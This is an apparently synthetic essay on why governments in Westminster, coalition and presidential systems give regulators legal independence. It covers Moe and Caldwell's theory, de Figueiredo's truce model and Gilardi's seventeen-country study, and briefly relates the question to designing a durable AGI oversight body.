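# Political uncertainty and independent regulators in parliamentary democracies

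## Parliamentary government, independent regulators and political uncertainty

An independent regulator is an unelected public body that has its own legal powers and is not run day to day by ministers. Such bodies license companies, decide on mergers and fine firms that break the rules. They were rare in Europe until the late twentieth century. In *Regulation after delegation*, a study of Britain, France, Germany and Italy, Thatcher (2002) found that governments set up most of them in the 1980s and 1990s, especially for utilities.

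Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, is a typical independent regulator. It licenses gas and electricity companies, imposes penalties on them, and sends a minister an annual report, which the minister must lay before Parliament. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, called creating such a body a paradox, because those who delegate a task normally keep control over whoever carries it out, and here the government deliberately gives some of that control up. One explanation is that ministers are thinking about who will succeed them. How plausible this is depends on how easily the next government can change the law.

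### Majorities and lawmaking

In a parliamentary system, voters elect a parliament, and the government is whichever group of politicians can hold a majority there. A government falls if it loses its majority, but while it keeps one it can change its leader without asking the voters. Britain's governing Labour Party did this in July 2026, when it forced out its prime minister, Keir Starmer, two years after he had won a landslide, and replaced him with Andy Burnham. Lawless (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham accuses UK of taking wrong turns since the 1980s* that 379 of the 403 Labour members of the House of Commons had nominated Burnham, and that he need not call a general election until 2029. The monarch formally offers the job, but only to the leader of the party that can command a majority in the Commons.

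In a parliamentary system, the majority that keeps the government in office also passes its laws. In the presidential system of the United States, voters elect the president and Congress separately, and a president whose party loses control of Congress stays in office. To become law, a bill normally needs a majority in both the House of Representatives and the Senate, plus the president's signature. If the president vetoes it, it needs two-thirds of both chambers.

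A veto player is an individual or group whose agreement is required to change the status quo, such as an existing law. The term comes from *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995). A party in a coalition government is a veto player. Tsebelis cites a Danish Liberal leader who recalled of his time in coalition, "We could stop everything we did not like." Presidential systems, federations and coalitions all have several veto players. Change gets harder as their number grows, as their aims diverge, and as each becomes more united internally.

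Britain has a Westminster system, a form of parliamentary government in which one party usually commands a majority and few other bodies can block its laws. Tsebelis counts only one veto player in such a system. That player is the governing party rather than its leader, as Starmer's experience shows. Many parliamentary democracies are not Westminster systems because coalitions govern them.

Undoing an agency can be harder in the United States than in Britain. Congress can strip an American agency of powers, break it up or abolish it, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). But the briefing also reports a warning from Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to cut the agencies' powers, since a president would probably veto a loss of his own regulatory power.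 A British government with a working majority can cut an agency's powers with the votes of its own members of parliament.

### How far a regulator stands from ministers

Insulation refers to rules that make it harder for politicians to direct, restaff, defund or abolish an agency. Lawmakers seldom make all of these rules strong or all of them weak. Gilardi scored 106 cases on such rules and found none fully independent.

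Appointments are the most visible way for ministers to influence a regulator, and ministers have kept that power at Ofgem. Ofgem's governing board is the Gas and Electricity Markets Authority. Under the *Utilities Act 2000* as originally passed, the Secretary of State (the cabinet minister responsible) appoints the chairman and at least two other members, and need only consult the chairman about the others. Elsewhere, the law may give the choice to the whole cabinet, to parliament, or to both, which makes it harder for one minister to install an ally.

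Under Schedule 1 of the Act, the minister can remove the chairman or any other member of the Gas and Electricity Markets Authority only for incapacity, misbehaviour, or breach of the rules on independence and impartiality, and not over a disagreement about policy. Members serve terms of five to seven years, so a chairman who took office in 2026 could expect to stay until at least 2031, two years after the next general election is due. The minister may renew a term once, which weakens this protection a little, because a member who hopes for a second term has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever grants it.

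American regulators have just lost most of their protection against being fired. The Federal Trade Commission, which handles competition and consumer protection, has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and its founding statute let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump fired two of them in March 2025, saying they did not fit his administration's priorities. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six justices to three, that the statutory protection violated the Constitution. The Congressional Research Service thinks that members of dozens of similar commissions now probably serve at the president's pleasure. The governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, kept their protection in a separate ruling the same day. A system with many veto players can therefore make an agency hard to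 abolish while its members remain easy to replace.

Budgets attract less attention. A regulator that is funded by industry fees and controls its own spending can plan without the finance ministry, unlike one that depends on a government grant. The power to hire staff and organise the office matters for the same reason. Thatcher found that regulators in the four countries he studied were small, though many faced large, well-resourced companies. He also found that governments rarely used their visible formal powers over regulators, with limits on resources the main exception.

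Ministers may also have the power to direct regulators. Members and staff of Ofgem, the British energy regulator, may not seek or take instructions that might compromise its independence in its designated regulatory functions. Yet the *Utilities Act 2000*, as later amended, allows ministers to issue a "strategy and policy statement". While one is in force, Ofgem must publish how it intends to further the statement's outcomes and explain in its annual report any failure to do what it said it would. The report must also set out any general directions from the minister. Ministers can therefore lawfully press their priorities on Ofgem, but must do so publicly.

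Some laws go further and let a politician reverse a regulator's decision. Germany's economics minister can overrule the Federal Cartel Office when it blocks a merger. Thatcher counted six such reversals between 1973 and 2000, the last in 1989.

All of these rules sit in the law that created the regulator, so whoever can change that law can change them. Section 1 of the Utilities Act created the new energy authority and abolished the two separate offices that had regulated gas and electricity since the 1980s. Section 2, which Parliament has since repealed, created a consumer council for the same industries. Political scientists call the end of an agency, whether by abolition, merger or replacement, agency termination. Nothing in the Act is entrenched, meaning protected from change by an ordinary parliamentary majority. In the United States, by contrast, the president's power to fire commissioners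 is now entrenched, because it rests on the Constitution and Congress cannot remove it by passing a law.

Ofwat, which regulates the prices and investment of water companies in England and Wales, faces abolition. The Institute for Government, a think tank, noted that ministers accepted a review's recommendation to scrap it before writing their full response. Johnson (2026), in *UK water legislation is a 'once-in-a-generation opportunity' for change*, described the plan as a merger of Ofwat's functions with the water duties of other public bodies. Poor performance in the sector prompted the decision, so it is weak evidence that new governments abolish regulators their rivals set up, but it does show how little prevents them from doing so. Drafting the water bill has delayed the plan. In a press release of 2 December 2026, *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*,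 the Liberal Democrats, an opposition party, were still demanding that ministers produce the bill.

The same bill contains a plainer case of one majority undoing another's work. The Water Act 1989, passed under Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government, stops the state from owning more than 1% to 3% of each big water company, depending on the company. The environment department, Defra, announced in *Pathway to stronger public control of the water industry revealed* that the government will remove those limits in England. Burnham told his party conference that repealing Thatcher's "ideological ban" would be the centrepiece of the bill, LBC reported in *PM announces new law to allow public ownership of water firms*. Labour could have repealed the ban at any point in its thirteen years in power from 1997 but did not, which shows that even a law that is easy to repeal can last a long time.

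### Why a government would tie its successor's hands

Political uncertainty is an incumbent's expectation that rivals with different aims may soon take office and undo its policies. Burnham's government has good reason for this expectation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that Labour regularly trailed Reform UK, an anti-immigration party, in the polls and had suffered catastrophic results in May's local elections.

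Alternation in office is the replacement of one governing party or coalition by another with different preferences. Labour's victory over the Conservatives in 2024 was an alternation, but the change from Starmer to Burnham was not, because the same party stayed in power. Governments can change often without much alternation. Gilardi gives the example of Italy in the late 1970s and early 1980s, where governments were short-lived but their partisan make-up barely changed. His measure of political uncertainty, replacement risk, therefore multiplies the chance of losing office by how much the partisan make-up of governments varies, so a country scores high only if both are high.

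A government in this position may try to make its policies hard for the next one to change. Gilardi quotes the political scientist Steven Vogel on how Thatcher's ministers designed the regulator for the newly liberalised telephone industry. Vogel argued that each British party wants to influence the bureaucracy and keep the other from doing so, and that Conservative leaders liked independent regulators partly because Labour could not easily capture them.

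But a regulator insulated from Labour is also insulated from the Conservatives, so a government that creates one constrains itself too. How much this matters to the founding party depends on how soon it expects to return to office. If it expects to govern for two of the next ten years, a regulator that keeps to its original brief will constrain its rivals for eight years and the party itself for two, which makes insulation worthwhile. If the parties instead swap places at every election, the regulator constrains each of them about half the time, and the founder gains much less. Rui de Figueiredo, a political scientist whose formal model Gilardi draws on, also concluded that the choice depends on both the risk of losing office and the chance of winning it back. The parties most likely to insulate regulators are those that seldom win elections but are currently in power.

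The bargain also assumes that the regulator will in practice do what its legal rules permit. Formal independence is the independence written into those rules. It can differ from actual independence, which is how far the agency decides free of political pressure. In Thatcher's figures on appointments from 1990 to 2001, none of the 33 senior British regulators had a publicly known party affiliation, compared with 30 of the 41 in Italy. Ministers in both countries could use appointments to reward loyalists, but Italian politicians did so far more often. No regulator in any of the four countries he studied was formally dismissed in those years. Thatcher was cautious about treating this as evidence of strong independence, since a government that never dismisses regulators may have less visible ways to influence them.

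A more basic objection to the whole strategy is that the next majority can remove whatever a government writes into a regulator's founding law. This objection is strongest in a Westminster system. Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell argued in 1994 that such systems would therefore insulate their agencies less, yet by Gilardi's count Britain's regulators are among the more independent in Western Europe. The disagreement matters for the design of a public body to oversee artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most tasks. Such a body would have the power to inspect, restrict or halt the development and use of AGI. Its restrictions would have to outlast the government that imposed them, so its designers need to know whether a regulator created by one majority still protects anything under the next.

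## The argument that Westminster systems insulate regulators less

Terry Moe, a Stanford political scientist, developed the American half of the argument in works from 1989 and 1990. He thought many students of public administration had left out politics when they held that the same principles of good organisation applied to government agencies and private firms. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo 2001) quotes passages from these works in which Moe traces the awkward design of American agencies to the fears of the people who campaigned for them. Moe and Michael Caldwell added the comparison with parliamentary government in a 1994 article.

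### Why American groups protect the agencies they win

The main actors in Moe's account are interest groups. A group such as the environmental movement seldom has more power in Washington than its opponents. When it does, it can get Congress to create an agency with a mandate it likes, but the group "does not own what it creates". If its opponents win the next election, they will have the legal right to redirect or weaken the agency.

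Politicians have their own reason to want policies to last. In Murray Horn's theory, which Moe summarised in *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), interest groups give legislators campaign money and other support in exchange for policies. A legislator cannot promise that a future Congress will keep a policy, and a group will offer less for a benefit that may disappear after the next election. Legislators who can make the benefit last can therefore ask for more.

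In 1989 Moe listed ways for a group to protect its agency. It can press for a law that sets out the agency's mandate and procedures in detail, so that a hostile appointee has little room to reinterpret them. It can ask for a professional staff, because professionals tend to defend their own autonomy. It can also oppose provisions that let politicians supervise the agency, try to have the agency placed in a friendly part of the government, and seek more influence for the courts at the expense of elected officials.

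Insulating an agency with a detailed mandate stops the next government from redirecting it, but also stops its staff from adapting to new problems. Gilardi's scores for European regulators measure how far the law keeps ministers away from a regulator. A regulator can score well and still have wide discretion, so the scores capture only part of what Moe meant by insulation.

Moe accepted that these devices make an agency worse at its job. He wrote that political uncertainty pushes groups towards designs they would never choose on technical grounds alone. His examples were the Environmental Protection Agency, which environmentalists wanted, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which consumer groups wanted. Both groups had been shut out of power for most of their history and could expect to be out again soon.

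*Controlling Administrative Power Under Systems of Separation of Powers* (Konstant, 2025) draws on Moe and Caldwell's article for several other reasons why American agencies are designed as they are. The losing side usually has enough votes in Congress to bargain over a new agency's design, and it uses them to weaken the agency. When labour unions won a federal workplace safety agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, they had to make concessions to business over its structure, including the creation of a separate institute for occupational safety. De Figueiredo reads Moe as saying that such concessions crippled the agency. Groups on all sides also worry that officials will follow their own ideas, so they ask for laws that leave officials little discretion.

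Presidents add to the conflict because they answer to the whole country and want a unified bureaucracy that they can direct, while members of Congress answer to narrower interests and try to keep parts of the bureaucracy out of the president's reach. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, gives the example of Harry Truman, who argued as a senator in 1938 that an independent commission should regulate the nation's waterways. Truman said that "transportation should be no political football." He thought a cabinet department would be too open to political interference, and he and his colleagues worried that policy would change abruptly with each new administration.

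### Why a shield can last in the United States

These protections do little if the next majority can repeal them. Moe argued that American laws are hard to repeal because they are hard to pass. Opponents of a law normally need the House, the Senate and the president to undo it, while the group that won it can usually stop them by keeping control of one of the three. Moe added in 2005 that people other than the agency's creators can defend it, including a weaker coalition or allies who come together for a single vote.

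A formula from de Figueiredo illustrates how large the effect could be. Suppose that two parties compete for three institutions, that each has a 50% chance of winning any one of them, and that a party can change the law only when it holds all three. Each party then has a one in eight chance of full control after any election, so a law passed by one party has an 87.5% chance of surviving the next election. In a Westminster parliament, where there is only one institution to win, the chance is 50%.

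The calculation assumes that the three results are independent. De Figueiredo admits that this is a strong assumption, since a party that wins the presidency will often do better in Congress too. The calculation also assumes that a party always repeals its rival's law when it can.

Moe and Caldwell (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Democratic Government*, argue that in the American system "whatever is formalized will tend to endure," and that the survival of anything embedded in law is virtually guaranteed. That goes too far, because Lewis reports that close to 60% of the federal agencies created since 1946 have ended, although those protected from the president lasted longer than the rest.

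Lewis doubts that the difficulty of passing laws fully explains why insulated agencies last, because new majorities do sometimes pass laws. He argues that rules limiting the president's influence also keep an agency's policies closer to what Congress wants, which gives Congress little reason to abolish it. This protection requires a legislature that has its own preferences and does not change hands whenever the executive does. In a Westminster system, the same election usually replaces both the government and its majority, so no friendly legislature remains to protect the agency.

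### What changes when one majority makes the law

The second half of the argument is that most of these pressures disappear in a Westminster system. In Konstant's account of the 1994 article, the next majority's power of repeal makes it "fruitless" to insulate an agency by law. If a British government wrote a rigid mandate for its regulator and filled the board with long-serving members, it would have to live with a rigid regulator, and its successor could still rewrite the Act.

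A Westminster government usually does not need the opposition's votes, so the opposition cannot bargain for a weaker agency. There is also no separately elected president to compete with parliament for control of the bureaucracy. Konstant describes the result as a single chain of command from voters through parliament and ministers to civil servants. An independent regulator breaks that chain, and a governing party that wants results has every reason to build unified agencies that have wide discretion and answer to a minister.

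Even if British legal protections for regulators proved durable, perhaps because new governments have more urgent things to do than repeal them, the lack of bargaining with the opposition and the lack of a rival president would still be reasons to expect fewer independent regulators in Britain than in the United States. If Britain has many of them anyway, that casts doubt on more than the point about repeal.

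The argument is harder to apply to parliamentary systems with coalition governments. Lewis limits the claim about weak legal protection to parliamentary systems with two main parties. In a coalition, each partner can block a change in the law, so legal protection ought to last longer than it would in Britain. Konstant thinks a coalition partner's veto is weaker than a president's, because a prime minister whose partner objects may be able to find another one, whereas lawmakers facing a president's veto cannot choose another president mid-term.

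By this reasoning, the United States should insulate its agencies most, coalition systems less, and Westminster systems least. Britain's high place in Gilardi's count does not fit this prediction well. The reasoning about repeal could still be right, because British governments may have had other motives for insulating regulators that outweighed the ease of repeal.

### What groups rely on instead of structure

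According to Lewis's summary, Moe and Caldwell expected politicians in Westminster systems to protect a policy against future reversal by making it politically painful to undo.

A government can make a policy harder to reverse by delivering the benefits early. If it privatises a company, for example, it can sell the shares to the public before the next election, and a successor that wants the company back will have to pay for it or face angry shareholders. Spreading the benefits widely also helps, because more voters then lose something if the policy ends.

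Politicians can also organise a policy's beneficiaries into a lobby that can defend it when it comes under attack. Britain's consumer council for gas and electricity might have been such a lobby, but its abolition suggests that an official body may be no safer than the regulator it is supposed to defend.

These methods suit policies with visible benefits, which regulators often don't provide. A regulator that holds down energy prices gives a modest benefit to millions of households, many of which could not name the regulator. The companies it regulates know exactly who it is and what it costs them. They may still defend it, for instance because it keeps ministers out of their pricing, but its survival then depends on the goodwill of the firms it is meant to control.

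A truce between the parties is another substitute, and de Figueiredo models how one could hold. He leaves out legal shields, noting that this fits parliamentary systems, where the next government can overturn them. In the model, two parties compete in repeated elections. The winner puts its own programme in place and decides whether to scrap its rival's. If it scraps the rival's, it gets a payoff of 1 and the rival gets nothing. If it keeps both, each party gets β, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff one election later is worth a fraction δ of the same payoff today. Each party leaves the other's programme in place as long as the other has always done the same.

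Take a party that wins each election with probability p. If it keeps the truce, it gets β every time, which is worth β/(1 − δ) in total. If it breaks the truce, it gets 1 now, and after that it gets 1 only when it wins, which adds δp/(1 − δ). Keeping the truce is at least as good when:

β ≥ 1 − δ + δp

With δ at 0.9, two evenly matched parties will keep the truce if β is at least 0.55. A party that wins 80% of elections will keep it only if β is at least 0.82, because it has less to fear from retaliation. Political uncertainty, which in Moe's account leads groups to protect their agencies with rules, can therefore also lead parties to leave each other's agencies alone.

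In this model the truce works only if β is above one half, meaning that the parties gain more in total from two surviving programmes than from one. That is plausible if one party cares most about energy prices and the other about workplace safety, but less so if they disagree about whether companies or the state should own the water supply. However, de Figueiredo shows that sufficiently risk-averse parties can also settle on a position between their two ideals. The model can explain why an agency survives a change of government, but not why a government would write the agency's independence into law, since in the model the law protects nothing.

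### A worked example

A short calculation shows how much depends on the ease of repeal. The example is hypothetical, and none of the authors above uses it.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to give a new regulator a legal shield. Let q be the chance that the government loses office, and s the chance that the shield survives a new majority. If the government loses and the shield survives, the government gains G from binding its successor. If it stays in office, it pays C, the cost of self-binding, because the regulator constrains the government that created it. Setting up the shield costs K in either case. The expected value of the shield is:

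value = qsG − (1 − q)C − K

Suppose the election is even, so that q = 0.5, and let G = 10, C = 3 and K = 1. If the shield has a 90% chance of surviving a new majority, as it might in the United States, it is worth 4.5 − 1.5 − 1 = 2.0, and the government should build it. If the chance is 20%, which is closer to what Moe and Caldwell would expect in a Westminster system, it is worth 1.0 − 1.5 − 1 = −1.5, and the government should not build it. The shield breaks even at a 50% chance of survival (s = 0.5). So far the example is consistent with their prediction.

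But the formula treats the two parties differently. The successor can repeal the shield, while the government that built it has to put up with it for as long as it stays in office. In a Westminster system a government can repeal its own Act as easily as its rival can, and if the regulator becomes a serious nuisance it may well do so. The government then pays the cost of self-binding only if the shield holds, which happens with probability s:

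value = s[qG − (1 − q)C] − K

With the same figures, the shield is worth 2.15 to the government at s = 0.9, −0.3 at s = 0.2, and zero at about s = 0.29.

| Chance that the shield survives | Value if only the successor can undo it | Value if the founder can undo it as easily |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.0 | 2.15 |
| 20% | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| Break-even | 50% | about 29% |

At 20%, the expected gain from binding the successor is 1.0 in both cases, but the government's expected loss from binding itself falls from 1.5 to 0.3 because it can escape four times out of five. Insulation that a government can reverse gives weak protection against a rival, and for the same reason it does little to constrain the government that creates it.

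The set-up cost is the main thing still discouraging the government, and it may be small. A government that is already passing a bill to open up an industry can add a few pages about the regulator's board. If K falls from 1 to 0.5, the shield is worth 0.2 even at s = 0.2, and the government should build it.

Moe and Caldwell's prediction still holds after this change, but in a weaker form. With these figures, durable insulation is still worth more than insulation that is easily undone, so American politicians still have the stronger reason to insulate regulators. But a Westminster government may also create many formally independent regulators, because it gives up little by doing so.

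The second formula probably exaggerates how easily a government can escape its own regulator. A minister who abolishes a body that her own party set up two years earlier is admitting a mistake, whereas a rival can present the same abolition as keeping a promise. If the shield has a 60% chance of holding against its founder and a 20% chance against the successor, its value is 1.0 − 0.9 − 1 = −0.9, about halfway between the results of the two formulas.

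The government's chance of losing office, q, also matters. In the second formula, the part in square brackets is positive only if q is above C/(G + C), which is about 0.23 here. If q is lower, the government loses by building a shield, and it loses more if the shield is durable.

De Figueiredo gets the result that electorally weak parties are the most likely to insulate by adding to his model the option of accepting a loss to make a programme permanent. As the two parties become more evenly matched, they become more likely to make the same choice. Both insulate if the loss is small, and neither does if it is large.

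How much a government gives up by binding itself may also affect when it acts. Boylan's *Bureaucratic Reform In Developing Countries* compares central bank reform in Venezuela and Poland and argues that presidents have reason to wait until the very end of their terms to insulate an agency, because they fear losing control and flexibility. A prime minister who can reverse the insulation has less reason to wait. If Westminster governments set up independent regulators early in their terms, that would suggest they do not expect to lose much by doing so.

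### Assumptions that evidence can test

Moe and Caldwell's argument assumes that s, the chance that a new government keeps the regulators it inherits, is low in Westminster systems. A new majority has the power to repeal them, but how often it does so is an empirical question. If new governments usually keep them, s is high, and a British government that expects to lose has as good a reason to insulate regulators as an American government does.

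The gain from binding a successor also depends on how much the parties disagree. If the opposition would run energy regulation in much the same way, the government has little to protect. Replacement risk reflects this disagreement. If the theory is right, countries with high replacement risk should have more independent regulators, and the link should be weaker where one party can change the law alone.

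Both formulas also assume that formal independence holds in practice. If ministers can steer the regulator through its budget or appointments, they give up little by making it formally independent, but they also do little to constrain their successors.

Moe and Caldwell assume that politicians design agencies with their successors in mind. A government might instead create an independent regulator because other countries have one, or because investors want it. If governments that feel safe in office create independent regulators as readily as those that expect to lose, fear of a successor is probably not the main motive.

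Westminster governments might give regulators formal independence because it protects them or because it is easy to withdraw. Either explanation could produce a large number of independent regulators in Britain, so formal independence alone is not enough to tell which is right. The two explanations predict different outcomes after an election brings in a party with different aims. If the protections work, the new government should mostly leave the regulators alone or fail in its attempts to change them. If the protections are merely easy to withdraw, it should be able to remove or rewrite the ones that get in its way.

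## Alternation in office and regulator independence in seventeen European countries

If governments insulate regulators because they fear their successors, regulators should be most independent where power often passes between parties with different aims. Gilardi tested this in 2005 on seventeen Western European countries, the fifteen that belonged to the European Union before its 2004 enlargement plus Norway and Switzerland. He compared them in seven sectors: telecommunications, electricity, financial markets, competition, pharmaceuticals, food safety and the environment. His analysis covers 106 of the 119 possible country-sector pairs.

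He found that regulators were more independent where alternation was more frequent, up to a point, and in countries with fewer veto players. The second finding is the reverse of what Moe and Caldwell's argument about Westminster systems suggests. Both findings rest on measures he had to build himself or adapt from other fields.

### Scoring a regulator's independence

The independence index comes from an earlier article, Gilardi's (2002) *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, which adapted a method economists had used for central banks. Gilardi sent officials at each agency a questionnaire about what the law says, such as how long the head serves and who controls the budget. Each answer to the 21 questions has a fixed score between 0 (least independent) and 1 (most independent). The questions fall into five groups, and the final score is the average of the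 five group averages, so each group counts for 0.20 of the total.

An imaginary rail regulator shows how this works.

| Group of questions | The law on the rail regulator | Scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the agency | Five-year term; one minister appoints; dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy; no other government job; one renewal allowed; must be independent | 0.60, 0, 0.67, 1, 0.50, 1 | 0.63 |
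| Management board | Five-year terms; the whole cabinet appoints; dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy; other government jobs with permission; unlimited renewals; no requirement to be independent | 0.60, 0.25, 0.67, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.34 |
| Relations with government and parliament | The law declares the agency independent; annual report to the government for information; the same to parliament; the government can overturn decisions under certain conditions | 1, 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.67 |
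| Money and organisation | Industry fees pay for it; agency and government control the budget together; the agency decides its own structure; agency and government share control of staffing | 1, 0.33, 1, 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Regulatory powers | The agency shares them with the government | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average of the five groups is 0.52, above the real average of 0.41. In 23 of the 106 real cases a ministry regulated directly, and Gilardi scored these as 0. The highest score was 0.83.

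Gilardi weighted the groups equally because that was simplest, and admitted that any way of combining them would be arbitrary. Oddly, the single question on regulatory powers therefore counts as much as all six questions about the agency's head. The rail regulator's score would rise from 0.52 to 0.67 if the law gave it sole authority over the railways, but would fall by only about 0.04 if the law let ministers dismiss its head and board at will. American commissioners lost their protection from such dismissal in June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, and the change would barely affect their agencies' scores on Gilardi's index.

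In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, Hanretty and Koop tried to use data to weight Gilardi's questions. They put the questions to regulators around the world and got answers from 175. They then adapted a technique from exam marking that identifies which questions separate strong candidates from weak ones. They used it to find which questions separate agencies with more formal independence from those with less. The length of board members' terms was the most informative item. Four items did not track independence at all: who appoints the head, who appoints the board, what the agency must report to parliament, and whether it has sole authority in its sector.

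Hanretty and Koop objected that the last of these confuses power with independence, since a regulator can use narrow powers without interference or wide powers as ministers wish. They also objected to how Gilardi scored silence in the law. If a statute did not mention whether board members may hold government jobs, he scored it as though it allowed them to, but lawmakers may have left the point out because nobody expected a minister to sit on the board. Hanretty and Koop dropped the four items and reran Gilardi's analysis with the remaining index. Some of his results held up better than others.

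### Measuring the chance of losing office to a rival

Gilardi calculated replacement risk for each country and year by multiplying the government's chance of losing office by the variation in partisan make-up. He set the chance of losing office at 1 divided by the government's actual duration in years, so a government that lasted four years counts as 0.25. He measured the variation as the standard deviation of partisan make-up over seven years.

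Suppose governments are scored from 1 (left) to 5 (right). In one country, a left-wing government holds office for four of seven years and a right-wing government for the other three. The standard deviation is about 2, so if governments there last four years, the chance of falling in a given year is 0.25 and replacement risk is about 0.5. In another country, a centrist coalition collapses every year and another replaces it. The chance of falling is 1, but the standard deviation is 0, so replacement risk is also 0. Each coalition's policies are safe because its successor holds the same position.

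The measure records what happened, not what ministers expected. If a government insulated a regulator because it was sure it would lose the next election, and then won, it would appear in the data as a long-lived government with a low risk of losing office. Such errors probably make the link between fear of defeat and insulation look weaker than it is.

The independence scores describe regulators at one point in time, so Gilardi used a single value of replacement risk for each country, the average of its yearly values from 1960 to 2000. These averages run from 0.03 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.25.

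Gilardi also had to account for what a party loses by binding itself, which depends on how soon it expects to return to office after a defeat. He had no direct measure of a party's chances of returning, so he reasoned that where average replacement risk is very high, parties must alternate in office often and losers can expect to be back quickly. If the theory is right, independence should rise with replacement risk and then fall when the risk is very high.

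### Independence peaks at fairly high risk

Gilardi fitted an equation that predicts a regulator's score from its sector and its country:

score = 0.047 + 0.324 (utilities) + 0.22 (finance and competition) + 1.489R − 1.899R² − 0.063V

R is the country's average replacement risk, and V is an index of its veto players on which zero is roughly the average country. The 0.324 applies to telecommunications and electricity regulators, and the 0.22 applies to financial and competition regulators. Neither applies to regulators of medicines, food or the environment. The equation accounts for 41% of the variation in scores.

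Because R has a positive coefficient and R² a negative one, the curve rises and then falls. It peaks at R = 1.489 ÷ (2 × 1.899), or about 0.39. For four values of R, the table shows how much replacement risk adds to the score and the total score the equation predicts for a country with an average number of veto players.

| Replacement risk | Added to the score | Predicted score, utility regulator | Predicted score, food, medicines or environment regulator |
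|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (lowest observed) | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 (mean) | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 0.39 (peak) | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 0.57 (highest observed) | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

Governments delegated most when risk was somewhat above the average country's. Regulator independence rises by 0.21 from the lowest risk to the mean, but by less than 0.04 from the mean to the peak. The country with the highest risk is about 0.06 below the peak, but its regulators are still far more independent than those in the most stable country.

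Gilardi explained this pattern by governments' reluctance to bind themselves. When the same parties nearly always govern, an independent regulator mainly constrains the parties that created it. When power changes hands very often, those parties soon return to office and face the regulator again. At intermediate levels of alternation, the regulator constrains their rivals at least as much as it constrains them.

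The fall at the top of the range is much less certain than the rise before it. Gilardi's figure for veto players is the average of three published measures. When he repeated the ordinary regression with each measure separately, the coefficient on R² stayed negative, but with two of the three it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. With Tsebelis's measure, the curve peaks at a replacement risk of about 0.64, which is higher than any country's in the data, so estimated independence rises across the whole observed range.

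Hanretty and Koop still found more independence where there was more alternation, but no fall where a quick return to office was likely. When they replaced Gilardi's scores with their revised ones and kept both R and R² in the equation, neither had a clear effect. When they dropped R², the coefficient on R was 0.53 and statistically significant. This linear estimate implies that regulators in the country with the highest risk would score about 0.29 more than those in the country with the lowest.

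Guardiancich and Guidi (2014) provided a further check in *The formal independence of regulatory agencies and Varieties of Capitalism*. They used Gilardi's index for 102 regulators in 16 countries, leaving out Luxembourg, and calculated replacement risk for 1990 to 2002 from a different source of data on governments. They too found that higher risk went with more independence, though they tested only for a linear relationship. France and Italy had the highest risk in their sample and rather independent regulators, which fits poorly with the idea that independence declines at the highest levels of risk.

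The loss of the inverted U matters because Gilardi used it to separate two explanations. Frequent changes of government also make it harder for investors to trust government promises, and a government might create an independent regulator to reassure them. If that were the reason, independence should keep rising with replacement risk. The fall at high risk was the main sign in this study that governments were thinking about their own return to office. If the fall is not real, the study still links alternation to independence, but it gives much less evidence about why.

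### Why sectors differ within one country

Sector mattered at least as much as replacement risk. Regulators of pharmaceuticals, food safety and the environment, which political scientists call social regulators, scored on average about half as high for independence as regulators of telecommunications and electricity. Finance and competition regulators scored in between. Sweden's medicines regulator, at 0.69, and Spain's electricity regulator, at 0.44, were exceptions.

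A government's fear that its successor will undo its policies does not easily explain this gap. An election that threatens its energy policy also threatens its food policy, and Gilardi gave every sector in a country the same replacement risk. Governments might have more reason to protect telephone policy than food hygiene policy if parties disagree about it more, but data with one value of replacement risk per country cannot test this. Gilardi attributes the gap to utilities' need for private investors, who cannot easily get their money back once they have built a network.

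The sector gap also appears in a different kind of model. In 23 cases a ministry regulates directly and the score is 0. These cases are a problem for an ordinary regression because they mix two decisions, whether to have a separate agency and how independent to make it. Gilardi tried two other methods. One, a tobit model, treats the zeros as cases that fell short of a threshold. It gave the same pattern as the ordinary regression, with a peak at the same level of risk.

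The other method, a Heckman selection model, separates the decision to create an agency from the decision about how independent to make it. Replacement risk and veto players strongly affected whether a country had a separate agency. Among the 83 agencies that existed, the only variable that clearly affected the degree of independence was whether the agency regulated a utility, which added about 0.13.

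Gilardi distrusted this result because the method works poorly when the same variables appear in both steps, as they did here. He may be right. But if the result holds, alternation leads governments to move a sector out of a ministry and has little effect on how strongly they protect the new agency. That is a weaker claim than the one his ordinary regression seems to support. It is still compatible with Moe's theory, since moving a task out of a ministry is itself a form of insulation. But Moe also expected anxious groups to fight over the detailed rules, and this model provides no evidence of that.

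### Britain and Ireland against Germany and Switzerland

Gilardi's country averages fit the prediction about Westminster systems poorly. Regulators in the United Kingdom, Ireland, France and Sweden were on average much more independent than those in Germany and Switzerland. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, reported medians from the same project that were below 0.3 in Germany and Austria and above 0.6 in Ireland and Italy.

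In the 2002 article, Britain's Oftel, which then regulated telecommunications, scored 0.74 for independence, the Medicines Control Agency 0.70, and Ofgem, the energy regulator, 0.64. The Financial Services Authority scored 0.56 and the Food Standards Agency 0.41. Germany's telecommunications regulator, by comparison, scored 0.48, and its electricity sector scored 0 because a ministry was in charge.

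Germany and Switzerland are federations governed by coalitions, so their laws are harder to change than Britain's. If insulating regulators from politicians is only worthwhile where it is hard to undo, German and Swiss regulators should have been more independent than British ones.

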